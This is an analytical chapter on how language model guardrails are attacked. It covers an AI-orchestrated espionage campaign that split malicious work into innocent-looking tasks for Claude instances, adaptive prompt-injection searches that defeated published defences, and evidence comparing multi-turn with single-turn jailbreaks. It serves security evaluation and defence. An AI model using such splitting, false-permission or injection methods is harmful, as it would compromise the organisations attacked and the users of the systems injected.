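Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes splitting on a larger scale. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

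The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code that broke each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances lacked the wider malicious context. The framework tracked the attack, collected results across sessions and adapted later requests to those results. The attackers also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work.

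The campaign combined splitting and feedback with a false claim of permission. In the table's terms, it was a series of adaptive rounds against a model that had little information about earlier rounds, though the company's systems had more. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the attack became visible only when someone looked across many requests. The guardrail therefore worked late, after intrusions had succeeded. The account contains no transcripts, so outsiders can't check how innocent the individual requests looked.

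Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of operating has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also reports that publicly available software now reproduces much of the framework.

Talos and Anthropic describe people seeking help that a model's developer forbids. Neither describes anyone extracting a secret from an operator's system prompt, so their accounts are better evidence about jailbreaks than about attempts to get the travel company's discount code.

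### How common are these methods?

Logs like these can show that a method exists and that it was enough to succeed in a particular case. They are much weaker evidence of how often attackers use it or how often it works, because the people in them are not a random sample.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that Talos obtained its material because attackers accidentally exposed it online. Careless attackers may be the ones who use simple methods, so the absence of sophisticated encoding in these logs is weak evidence about careful attackers, whose logs nobody has found. Talos does not report the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate an attack success rate from its examples.

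Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and only what its systems or investigators notice. It describes the cases in the September 2026 report as the most notable ones, not typical misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger but also selective sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year, chosen because enough was known about what their users had done. The share of users they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

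The distortion can be large. Suppose that, of 1,000 attackers, 900 rely on a simple false claim and 100 spread a split task over many accounts. If investigators catch 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, their sample contains 180 attackers from the first group and two from the second. Only about 1% of attackers would appear to split tasks, when the true share is 10%.

Reported cases probably undercount split requests, since splitting is designed to leave nothing suspicious in any one place, although publishing the most striking cases has the opposite effect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers still used simple false personas and that some now register and replace accounts automatically. A reliable estimate of how common splitting is would need a random sample of ordinary traffic, including conversations that set off no alarm,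 and a way to tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

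## Attacks adapted to a particular defence

An attacker can learn a lot from a model's replies and still deliver the final attack as a single message. Suppose a hotel owner wants a travel assistant to recommend her hotel above all others. She opens an ordinary customer account and asks the assistant to summarise a test page containing a hidden instruction. The assistant ignores the instruction, so she rewords it and tries again, perhaps 2,000 times, until one version works reliably. She then puts that version on the hotel's real page, which the assistant reads once when a customer asks about the hotel.

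Her page is an adaptive attack, meaning an attack changed in response to the defence or to the model's earlier replies. A fixed script is not adaptive, even if it runs over many turns. Software can adapt an attack much further than a person can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier automated method that makes about 256,000 queries to tune a text only 20 tokens long.

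If the hotel owner tests her message on her own copy of the system, built from the same model and filter, the travel company might never see the failed versions. Its logs will contain only the one that succeeded.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should need to stay secret, because an army can change a key quickly but can't replace its whole system every time someone captures a manual. Security researchers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and they test defences assuming that the attacker knows the design.

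The assumption is realistic for many language model guardrails. Anyone can download several of the filters that companies use, and researchers publish papers on how their defences work. An attacker can also learn about an undisclosed filter by sending it messages and noting which ones it blocks. Most guardrails also have no equivalent of a key. If outsiders learn how to get past the travel company's filter, the company has to retrain the filter or buy another one, whereas it could replace a leaked key with a new random number.

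Nasr and colleagues argue that most tests of language model defences ignore this principle. Many researchers test a new defence with a static attack, a fixed set of messages that worked on some earlier model. Others run a general-purpose attack program with little compute and don't adapt it to the defence. The same thing happened with image classifiers, where researchers regularly broke defences published at leading conferences using variants of simple, known attacks.

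### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences to show how much difference adaptation makes. Each attack repeatedly proposed messages, scored the results, and used the most promising messages to write new ones. They ran this loop in four ways.

Gradient-based search uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would bring the attacker closer to their goal. It works well against image classifiers, but text is made of separate tokens that can't change by tiny amounts. The researchers found the method unreliable and used it on only one defence. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model generated a message, received the reply and a score, and tried again for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 of these sessions for each test case and trained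 the attacking model on the results.

Their third method was an evolutionary search. A language model rewrote earlier candidates, another model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the best went on to the next round. The search was limited to 800 queries to the target. The fourth method was human red-teaming, in which people test a system by attacking it. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the target's reasoning and its use of tools but didn't know which defences might be present.

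The table shows results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles things like email, calendars and travel bookings. The adaptive figures come from the evolutionary search. For the filters and MELON, the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Family | Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added prompt text | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
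| Training against known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The other four defences did no better. RPO, an automatically tuned protective prompt, let through 96% of jailbreaks from the gradient method and 98% from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also succeeded every time against circuit breakers and against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while it processes the suspicious text, since an injection should distract the model from doing so. The attacks bypassed that check and got the target model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

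MELON also relies on a secret: it runs the agent a second time with a different task, hidden from the attacker, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it, so secrecy lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points.

Many of the successful messages did not look like attacks and often presented the attacker's task as a routine step that the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't help much if the model treats the extra step as part of that request. A filter that blocked every message of this kind would also block many ordinary workplace notes.

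### How much of the protection came from the defence

A low static score may reflect the underlying model rather than the defence. The 1% in the table comes from running Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, on top of MetaSecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack every time with no added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of cases.

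The case against these defences is also weakest on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, but on that model Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. They expect that a larger search budget would raise these rates, which is plausible, but a defence that makes attackers work harder is still useful. PIGuard also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

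The competition produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These totals show that people could beat the defences, but they don't measure how hard it was. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. For four of the six models that people attacked with and without Spotlighting, the success rate was higher with it. These rates are hard to interpret because the entrants ranged from experts to beginners, and the prizes for the shortest attack encouraged people to keep submitting after they had won.

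At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because it counts all of them as a single attacker and gives the search only one run. Of the three entrants who attempted all 29 scenarios alone, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

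People may since have lost that advantage. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect prompt injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. If automated attackers this capable become widely available, adapting an attack will no longer require much skill or patience.

### Were the tests fair to the defences?

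Nasr and colleagues gave their search more information than most real attackers have. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each try, which showed whether a rewording had made a message look less suspicious even if the filter still blocked it. A visitor to the travel company's website would see only a refusal. The researchers justify this in general by Kerckhoffs's principle, and their results with human attackers support it, since the entrants had much less feedback and still beat every defence they faced. An attacker can also download some filters and calculate the scores directly, but not Model Armor, which is a proprietary Google product.

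Another objection is that any defence might fail against an attacker with unlimited time. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and that a day's work for a cluster of ordinary processors is far less than the effort needed to break modern encryption. Their measurements are a better reply, because most searches used far fewer than the 800 queries they were allowed. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was 13 with no defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. The median was 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

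Still, the difference between 13 and 110 queries could matter to the travel company. If the attacker rehearses on the company's system and not on a copy, the company might notice a customer who makes a hundred strange requests in an afternoon. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

A third complaint is that they mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas real products combine several. They respond that their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails. When they added PIGuard to MetaSecAlign, the search's success rate fell from 96% to 64%.

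The 12 defences all depend in some way on a model judging text correctly. The researchers left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading anything untrusted, because an injection could not change the plan and would certainly fail in most of their scenarios. Such systems can handle only some tasks. The results are strong evidence that a near-zero score on a static test means little, but they don't show that every possible defence will fail.

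### The chance that one of many attempts succeeds

Resampling gives an attacker more chances without any adaptation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once within 15 attempts, a 50% chance within 69, and a 63% chance within 100.

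Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the next, but often it does. If p is an average over easy and hard targets, the formula gives too high a figure, because most of the later failures are on the hard ones. The figure is also too high if the defender bans the attacker's account after a few failures, or if the attacker sends the same message to a model whose replies contain no randomness, since 100 attempts are then no more likely to succeed than one.

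Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who improves with each reply is more likely to succeed on later attempts, so a formula based on the first attempt's success rate underestimates the overall chance of success. These effects can occur together and partly cancel out, so a result that matches the formula doesn't prove that the attempts were independent.

### Fifteen rounds against a model with no memory

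The formula helps in interpreting the benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The benchmark set three leading models to attack three others in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies and changed its approach over as many as 15 rounds. The defender treated every message as a new conversation, so the attacker could learn from the replies but could not build up an attack across messages.

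The attacker's first message succeeded 0–1% of the time. Over 15 rounds, the success rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%, depending on the defender. Repeated attempts without any adaptation could explain much of this increase, since 15 independent attempts at 1% each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Independent attempts would need success rates of only about 0.6% to 1.4% each to produce the observed range.

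The first-message rates are too imprecise to settle the matter. The researchers released 945 transcripts from the three attackers and three defenders, or 315 for each defender, so a rate of 1% represents about three successes. A defender with no failures in 315 first messages could still have a true failure rate close to 1%. An attacker that expects 15 rounds may also use the first one to explore, so the first-message rate may understate how often it could succeed with a single serious attempt.

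There is some reason to think adaptation helped. The defenders' weaknesses were concentrated in particular scenarios. In one, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against each of the other two defenders. When difficulty varies this much, at least one of 15 independent attempts with an average success rate of 1% should succeed less than 14% of the time, so more of the observed success could be due to adaptation. A direct test would give the same attacker 15 attempts without showing it any replies. Comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, such as Cisco's, need a similar control.

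Jain and colleagues also found that pooling the three attackers' results gave up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best attacker alone. A defender who tests a product with only one attacking model is therefore likely to miss many attacks that would succeed.

### What system cards report

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the spring 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that Anthropic reported injection success for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, also reports success by number of attempts.

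The next table compares published figures for Anthropic's models with what the formula predicts from the success rate of one attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Opus 4.6 figures are for an agent that operates a graphical interface without additional safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the tests that produced the other figures.

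| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The reported success rate is below the formula's prediction in every row, and for Opus 4.5 the gap grows with the number of attempts. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If every attempt failed on 37% of the scenarios for Opus 4.5, and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, the overall success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures could fit just as well, and the hardest scenarios probably aren't impossible. But the calculation shows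 that the average success rate for a single attempt can be as low as 4.7% even when a persistent attacker is nearly certain to succeed on a large group of tasks.

Attack success also depends on the type of task. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without safeguards. On the graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

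Newer models are considerably more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

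Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its tests of agents, so resistance to injection doesn't guarantee resistance to misuse by the user. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios for browser agents in Anthropic's own software. Even if each scenario counted as one independent attempt, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 2%.

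These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's figures and 27.0% in OpenAI's, presumably because the attacks or the test conditions differed. That seven-point gap is nearly as large as the attack success rate for Astra.

The Gray Swan figures for Astra also leave out most of what Nasr and colleagues mean by adaptation. The benchmark consists of 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held earlier in 2026, before Astra's release. People had developed those attacks against other models, so each of the 15 attempts uses an existing message. An attacker who could tune a message to Astra might do better.

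OpenAI has a separate test that comes closer to this, in which automated attackers converse with the model and change strategy in response to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. The test covers jailbreaks of the model alone, without the filters used in the finished product.

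## Whether conversation adds anything beyond extra attempts

An attacker who takes ten turns with the travel assistant may get the discount code more often than one who sends a single message, simply because each turn is another chance to get past the guardrail. If that is the whole explanation, the travel company could get most of the protection it needs by limiting how many messages a customer can send. If the conversation itself also helps the attacker, the company needs a guardrail that still works late in a long exchange as well.

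The argument that multi-turn attacks are a distinct danger depends on two claims. The first is that they succeed more often than single-turn attacks. The second is that the comparison holds fixed the attackers' goals, the number of attempts they get and the standard for success. If both claims are true, the conversation itself must weaken the guardrail.

### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

Much of the recent evidence on success rates comes from Cisco, the networking company that owns Talos. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models (those with private parameters) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt between turns. The table gives the attack success rates for nine of the models.

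| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

At least ten of the 15 models, including all five from Anthropic, did worse against multi-turn attacks than single-turn ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5, for example, rose by nine percentage points, and the margin of error with about 466 attacks is roughly three. The true margin may be wider, because Cisco grouped about five attacks into each conversation and their results may be related. Unlike most of the models, all three of Amazon's Nova models did much better against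 multi-turn attacks, which succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite.

Cisco sells guardrails, so it gains if buyers conclude that models can't resist attacks without added protection. In its summary of the results, Cisco argues that security has to move outside the model and that the findings should inform products like its own AI Defense. The tests covered models without the system prompts and filters that an operator would normally add, so the rates don't measure how often a finished product would fail.

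Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (November 2025), found multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, with a high of 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. Ten independent single-turn attempts would also raise a low success rate nearly tenfold, so the ratio alone doesn't show that conversation adds anything beyond extra attempts.

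### Were the two sets of attacks comparable?

Conley and Chang call their evaluation "paired", but they pair only each model's single-turn and multi-turn scores. They describe the design as "comparative rather than causal", and they don't state in their description of the method that the single-turn prompts and the multi-turn attacks pursued the same goals. Cisco's researchers compiled the prompts to cover many topics and to include some that often succeed. The report sorts the single-turn prompts by content such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and the multi-turn attacks by categories such as murder, human exploitation and prompt extraction. Among multi-turn categories with at least 50 attacks, success ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, so a different mix of topics could easily shift a model's average by ten percentage points or more.

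The comparison also didn't hold the number of chances constant, since a single-turn attack consisted of one message and one reply, while a multi-turn attack had several of each. Conley and Chang list turn depth among what they analysed but don't report how many turns the attacks took. They also used the existing success labels without rechecking them, so any difference in how Cisco labelled the two kinds of attack would have carried over into the results.

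Their main conclusion, that a good single-turn score doesn't guarantee a good multi-turn score, holds despite these problems. A company choosing a model can act on it without knowing the cause, but it can't determine from their data whether the conversation, the extra attempts or the choice of prompts made the difference.

Of the five main strategies used in the multi-turn attacks, Crescendo, which relies most on build-up, had the lowest success rate, at 20.04%. Role-play, which an attacker can set up in one message, had the highest, at 29.89%. This is slight evidence against the idea that conversation gradually makes a model more likely to comply. The gap is modest, though, and Cisco's attackers may simply have been better at role-play.

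### How many retries would give the same result?

Suppose that conversation does nothing except provide more chances, and that each chance succeeds independently at the single-turn rate. The formula for repeated attempts then gives the number of tries N that would turn a single-turn rate p into a multi-turn rate q:

N = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

About five tries for Opus 4.5 (N = 5.3), ten for GPT-5.4 (N = 10.2) and seven for Gemini 3 Pro (N = 6.6) would produce the increases that Cisco measured. Conversations of five to ten turns are ordinary, so these figures are compatible with the attackers having gained only extra chances.

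These success rates don't prove that extra attempts alone could explain the multi-turn result, because the prompts probably varied in difficulty. Suppose four-fifths of the prompts could never succeed against GPT-5.4 and each of the rest succeeded 13.7% of the time. The average for a single attempt would still be 2.74%, but no number of retries could make more than 20% of the prompts succeed, which is less than the multi-turn rate of 24.68%.

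The results for the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast are harder to explain by retries alone. Both are the same model, one with reasoning turned on and one with it off, and Cisco tested them in the same way. If retries were the only cause, conversation should have given attackers the equivalent of about the same number of tries against each version. It gave them the equivalent of 5.1 tries against the version without reasoning and 2.1 against the version with it. Reasoning might have helped the model most in long conversations, or it might have left the remaining weaknesses concentrated in a few requests, so that retrying the others achieved little.

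The Nova results are the clearest problem for both explanations, because neither extra attempts nor a conversation that weakens the guardrail can lower an attacker's success rate. The two sets of prompts may have differed in a way that affected Nova's results, for example if the single-turn set contained many prompts that exploited a particular weakness. If so, the choice of prompts can change a score by 26 points or more, which is more than the change Cisco found for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Alternatively, the Nova models may have recognised the attacks more easily over several turns, or lost track of what the attacker wanted. Whether conversation helps or hinders the attacker would then depend on the model.

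Cisco could have tested the retry explanation directly by sending each of the 2,006 single-turn prompts ten times. This would have taken 20,060 requests per model and shown how much repetition alone raises the attack success rate.

### Budgets and judges can change the ranking

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on the number of chances it gets and the choice of judge. They ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 forbidden requests, first with the settings from each attack's original paper, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts after a failure. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with a stricter test that required three judges to agree that the attack had succeeded. The table gives the results against GPT-5, a model from 2025.

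| Attack | Original settings | Limited exchanges | Three judges agree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With its original settings, Chain of Attack seemed more than three times as effective as Crescendo. When both had the same limits and had to satisfy the same judges, Crescendo did better. Chain of Attack had relied heavily on backtracking whenever a conversation went badly, and its own judge was lenient. Foot-in-the-Door hardly needed the extra exchanges, but most of its apparent successes failed the stricter test.

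If these conditions can reverse the order of two multi-turn attacks, they can also distort a comparison between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly concludes that jailbreak success depends on factors including the attempt budget and the evaluator, and recommends that researchers fix attempt budgets in advance.

Zhang and colleagues didn't include a single-turn attack as a control, so their results can't show whether conversation adds anything beyond extra attempts. In one test, however, they ran a single fixed strategy many times and let chance vary the wording. That strategy eventually did about as well as a method that planned a different strategy for every run, so multi-turn attacks also benefit a great deal from repetition.

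They also found that the two attacks that held up best, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message in response to the conversation so far, which may mean that using the model's replies helps. But an attacker can use replies even if the model forgets them, as Jain and colleagues showed with adaptive rounds against models without memory. So an advantage for adaptive attacks is not evidence that the history in the model's input weakened its guardrail.

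### One technique can account for most of an average

Even a well-controlled average can misrepresent multi-turn attacks as a group. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that authorise payments, measures how often an attacker gets an agent to make a prohibited transfer. Across the six attack categories it compares, multi-turn attacks succeeded in 130 of 34,913 tries and single-turn attacks in 10 of 36,637, so the multi-turn rate was about 14 times as high.

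Of the 130 successful multi-turn attacks, 112 used forged receipts, all in one cluster of sessions. Excluding forged-receipt attacks, 18 multi-turn and nine single-turn attacks succeeded, in similar numbers of tries. The multi-turn rate was still about twice as high, but with so few successes the difference could easily be chance. Forged receipts may need a conversation to work, since a receipt is more believable if it seems to confirm something the agent discussed earlier. That would be a weakness in how agents handle receipts, and training a model to be wary of long conversations in general might not correct it.

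The benchmark also shows that an attack can count as multi-turn even when it succeeds on the first turn. At its fifth level, the prompt told the agent to make the payment call, and 51.6% of the 3,408 multi-turn outcomes were transfers on the first turn. When a study counts every success within ten turns as a multi-turn success, readers can't tell how many came on the first turn unless it also reports the turn on which each attack succeeded.

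### The same words in one message or several

Researchers can separate the effect of turns from the effect of wording by sending the same text as one message and as several. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) did this with disguised harmful requests in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. In the multi-turn version, they split each request into fragments and the model replied after every fragment. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which those companies have since replaced, and labelled the replies by hand. The requests succeeded 21.0% of the time as single messages and 24.1% of the time as fragments.

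The two formats differed little on average but more on individual models. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a series of messages and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a series also worked as a single message, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that a model can be safe against one format and vulnerable to the other.

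The evidence for this is thin, because each prompt was run only once in each format and a model's replies vary by chance. If a request had a 50% chance of success in both formats, two-thirds of the requests that succeeded at least once would succeed in only one format. The Opus results are more useful, and they lean towards conversation. The Opus percentages would fit 12 successful attacks, of which five worked only as a series of messages and one only as a single message. If the numbers were that small, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

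The results also depended on whether the models understood the attacks. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single messages and only 16.7% of the series, so some attacks failed because the model was confused. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the attacks that a model understood, the success rates were 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for series. A more capable model might therefore be easier to attack over several turns, although the two groups of understood attacks didn't contain exactly the same requests. Confusion may also explain the low multi-turn success rates against Amazon's Nova models, but Cisco didn't measure how well they understood the attacks.

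Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) later tried the reverse in *M2S*, condensing conversations into one message, and found that the attacks often still succeeded. This agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that pasting a whole conversation into one user message hardly changed a model's internal activity. In such cases the attack depends on the conversation's content, and its division into turns matters little.

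However, Gibbs and colleagues only tested splitting a prompt mechanically into parts. They didn't use the early turns to get the model to agree to something or discuss a topic before making the real request. An attacker who did this might gain much more than three percentage points.

### The last message with and without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested build-up more directly. They asked whether conversational history is necessary at all, a question they credit to *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang et al., 2025). They used GPT-5 to generate 1,500 scripted five-turn conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each script about an illegal activity starts with general questions and ends with a request that the model should refuse, along with a professional reason for asking. Seven models received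 every final message twice, once after the first four turns and once in a new conversation.

| Model | Illegal activities, without history | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, without history | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
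| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The result for GPT-4o Mini on illegal activities is the strongest evidence here that a conversation can weaken a guardrail. Both conditions end with the same message, which the attacker sends only once. Without the conversation history, the attack succeeds 0.7% of the time, so an attacker would need about 58 independent tries to match the 33.5% rate with history. Even at 1.4%, the top of the margin of error, the attacker would need about 29. The scripted messages also don't depend on the model's replies, so feedback can't explain the difference.

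Results for the other models make it hard to generalize. History had little effect on Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resisted almost every attack. For GPT-5 Mini, history reduced the success rate on offensive content by more than ten points, well beyond the margin of error. While designing the scripts, Kumarappan and Mujoo had noticed that more frequent mentions of a sensitive topic led to more refusals. Earlier turns can apparently make a model either more or less likely to refuse. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could behave differently in either direction.

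The test also has two weaknesses that favour the conversations. Kumarappan and Mujoo had tried several scripts and kept the ones that worked best. Their judge was also lenient on illegal activities, because it counted any actionable detail as a success. For example, it counted a GPT-4o Mini reply that listed commonplace facts about burglary, such as that burglars look for homes whose owners are at work. Four turns of general discussion may make a model more willing to talk about a crime in general terms, which is less serious than giving instructions. The judge's verdicts matched those of human raters 98% of the time, but the raters used the same rules.

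Sending the final message alone also removes the information in the earlier turns, which contain questions about the law and past cases, along with the model's answers. The test therefore can't distinguish the effect of having a conversation from the effect of surrounding a request with respectable material. A third condition, with all five messages and the replies pasted into one message, would separate the two. If that message also succeeded about a third of the time against GPT-4o Mini, a single message could exploit the weakness too.

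Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend a defence they call pretext stripping, in which the system rechecks the final request without the preceding conversation. For GPT-4o Mini this would probably work well on illegal activities, since the model rarely complied with the bare request. GPT-5 complied with 28.9% of the bare requests, so the check would let many through. It also wouldn't stop harmless-looking questions about the travel company's discount code.

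### Scripts that researchers selected because they worked

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns and reports that they had a large advantage over single-turn prompts. The advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by as much as 44.8 percentage points.

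The comparison is unfair to the single-turn prompts. Song and colleagues used models they had trained in several rounds to generate new conversations, and kept only those that had already succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of test models and judges. They used a different program to write the single-turn prompts and didn't filter them in the same way.

They also ran a smaller test without that advantage, using their generators to turn each of 50 harmful requests from another collection into conversations of two to six turns and of seven to ten turns.

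| Target model | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The conversations did better in every case, but by much less than in the main comparison. With 50 requests, a rate of 8% means four successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Only the two-to-six-turn result for Llama is outside that range. More turns didn't reliably help, since longer conversations did worse than shorter ones against Llama. The generators also rewrote the requests, so better wording could explain some of the gain.

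Repeating an attack raised its success rate much more than conversation did. Against the DeepSeek model, as scored by one judge, the scripts in the full collection succeeded 26.6% of the time on the first try, 66.5% within five tries and 77.9% within ten. Repetition therefore added 51 percentage points, compared with 3 to 13 points for turning a request into a short conversation in the smaller test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests, but it shows that a few unreported retries could easily outweigh any effect of conversation.

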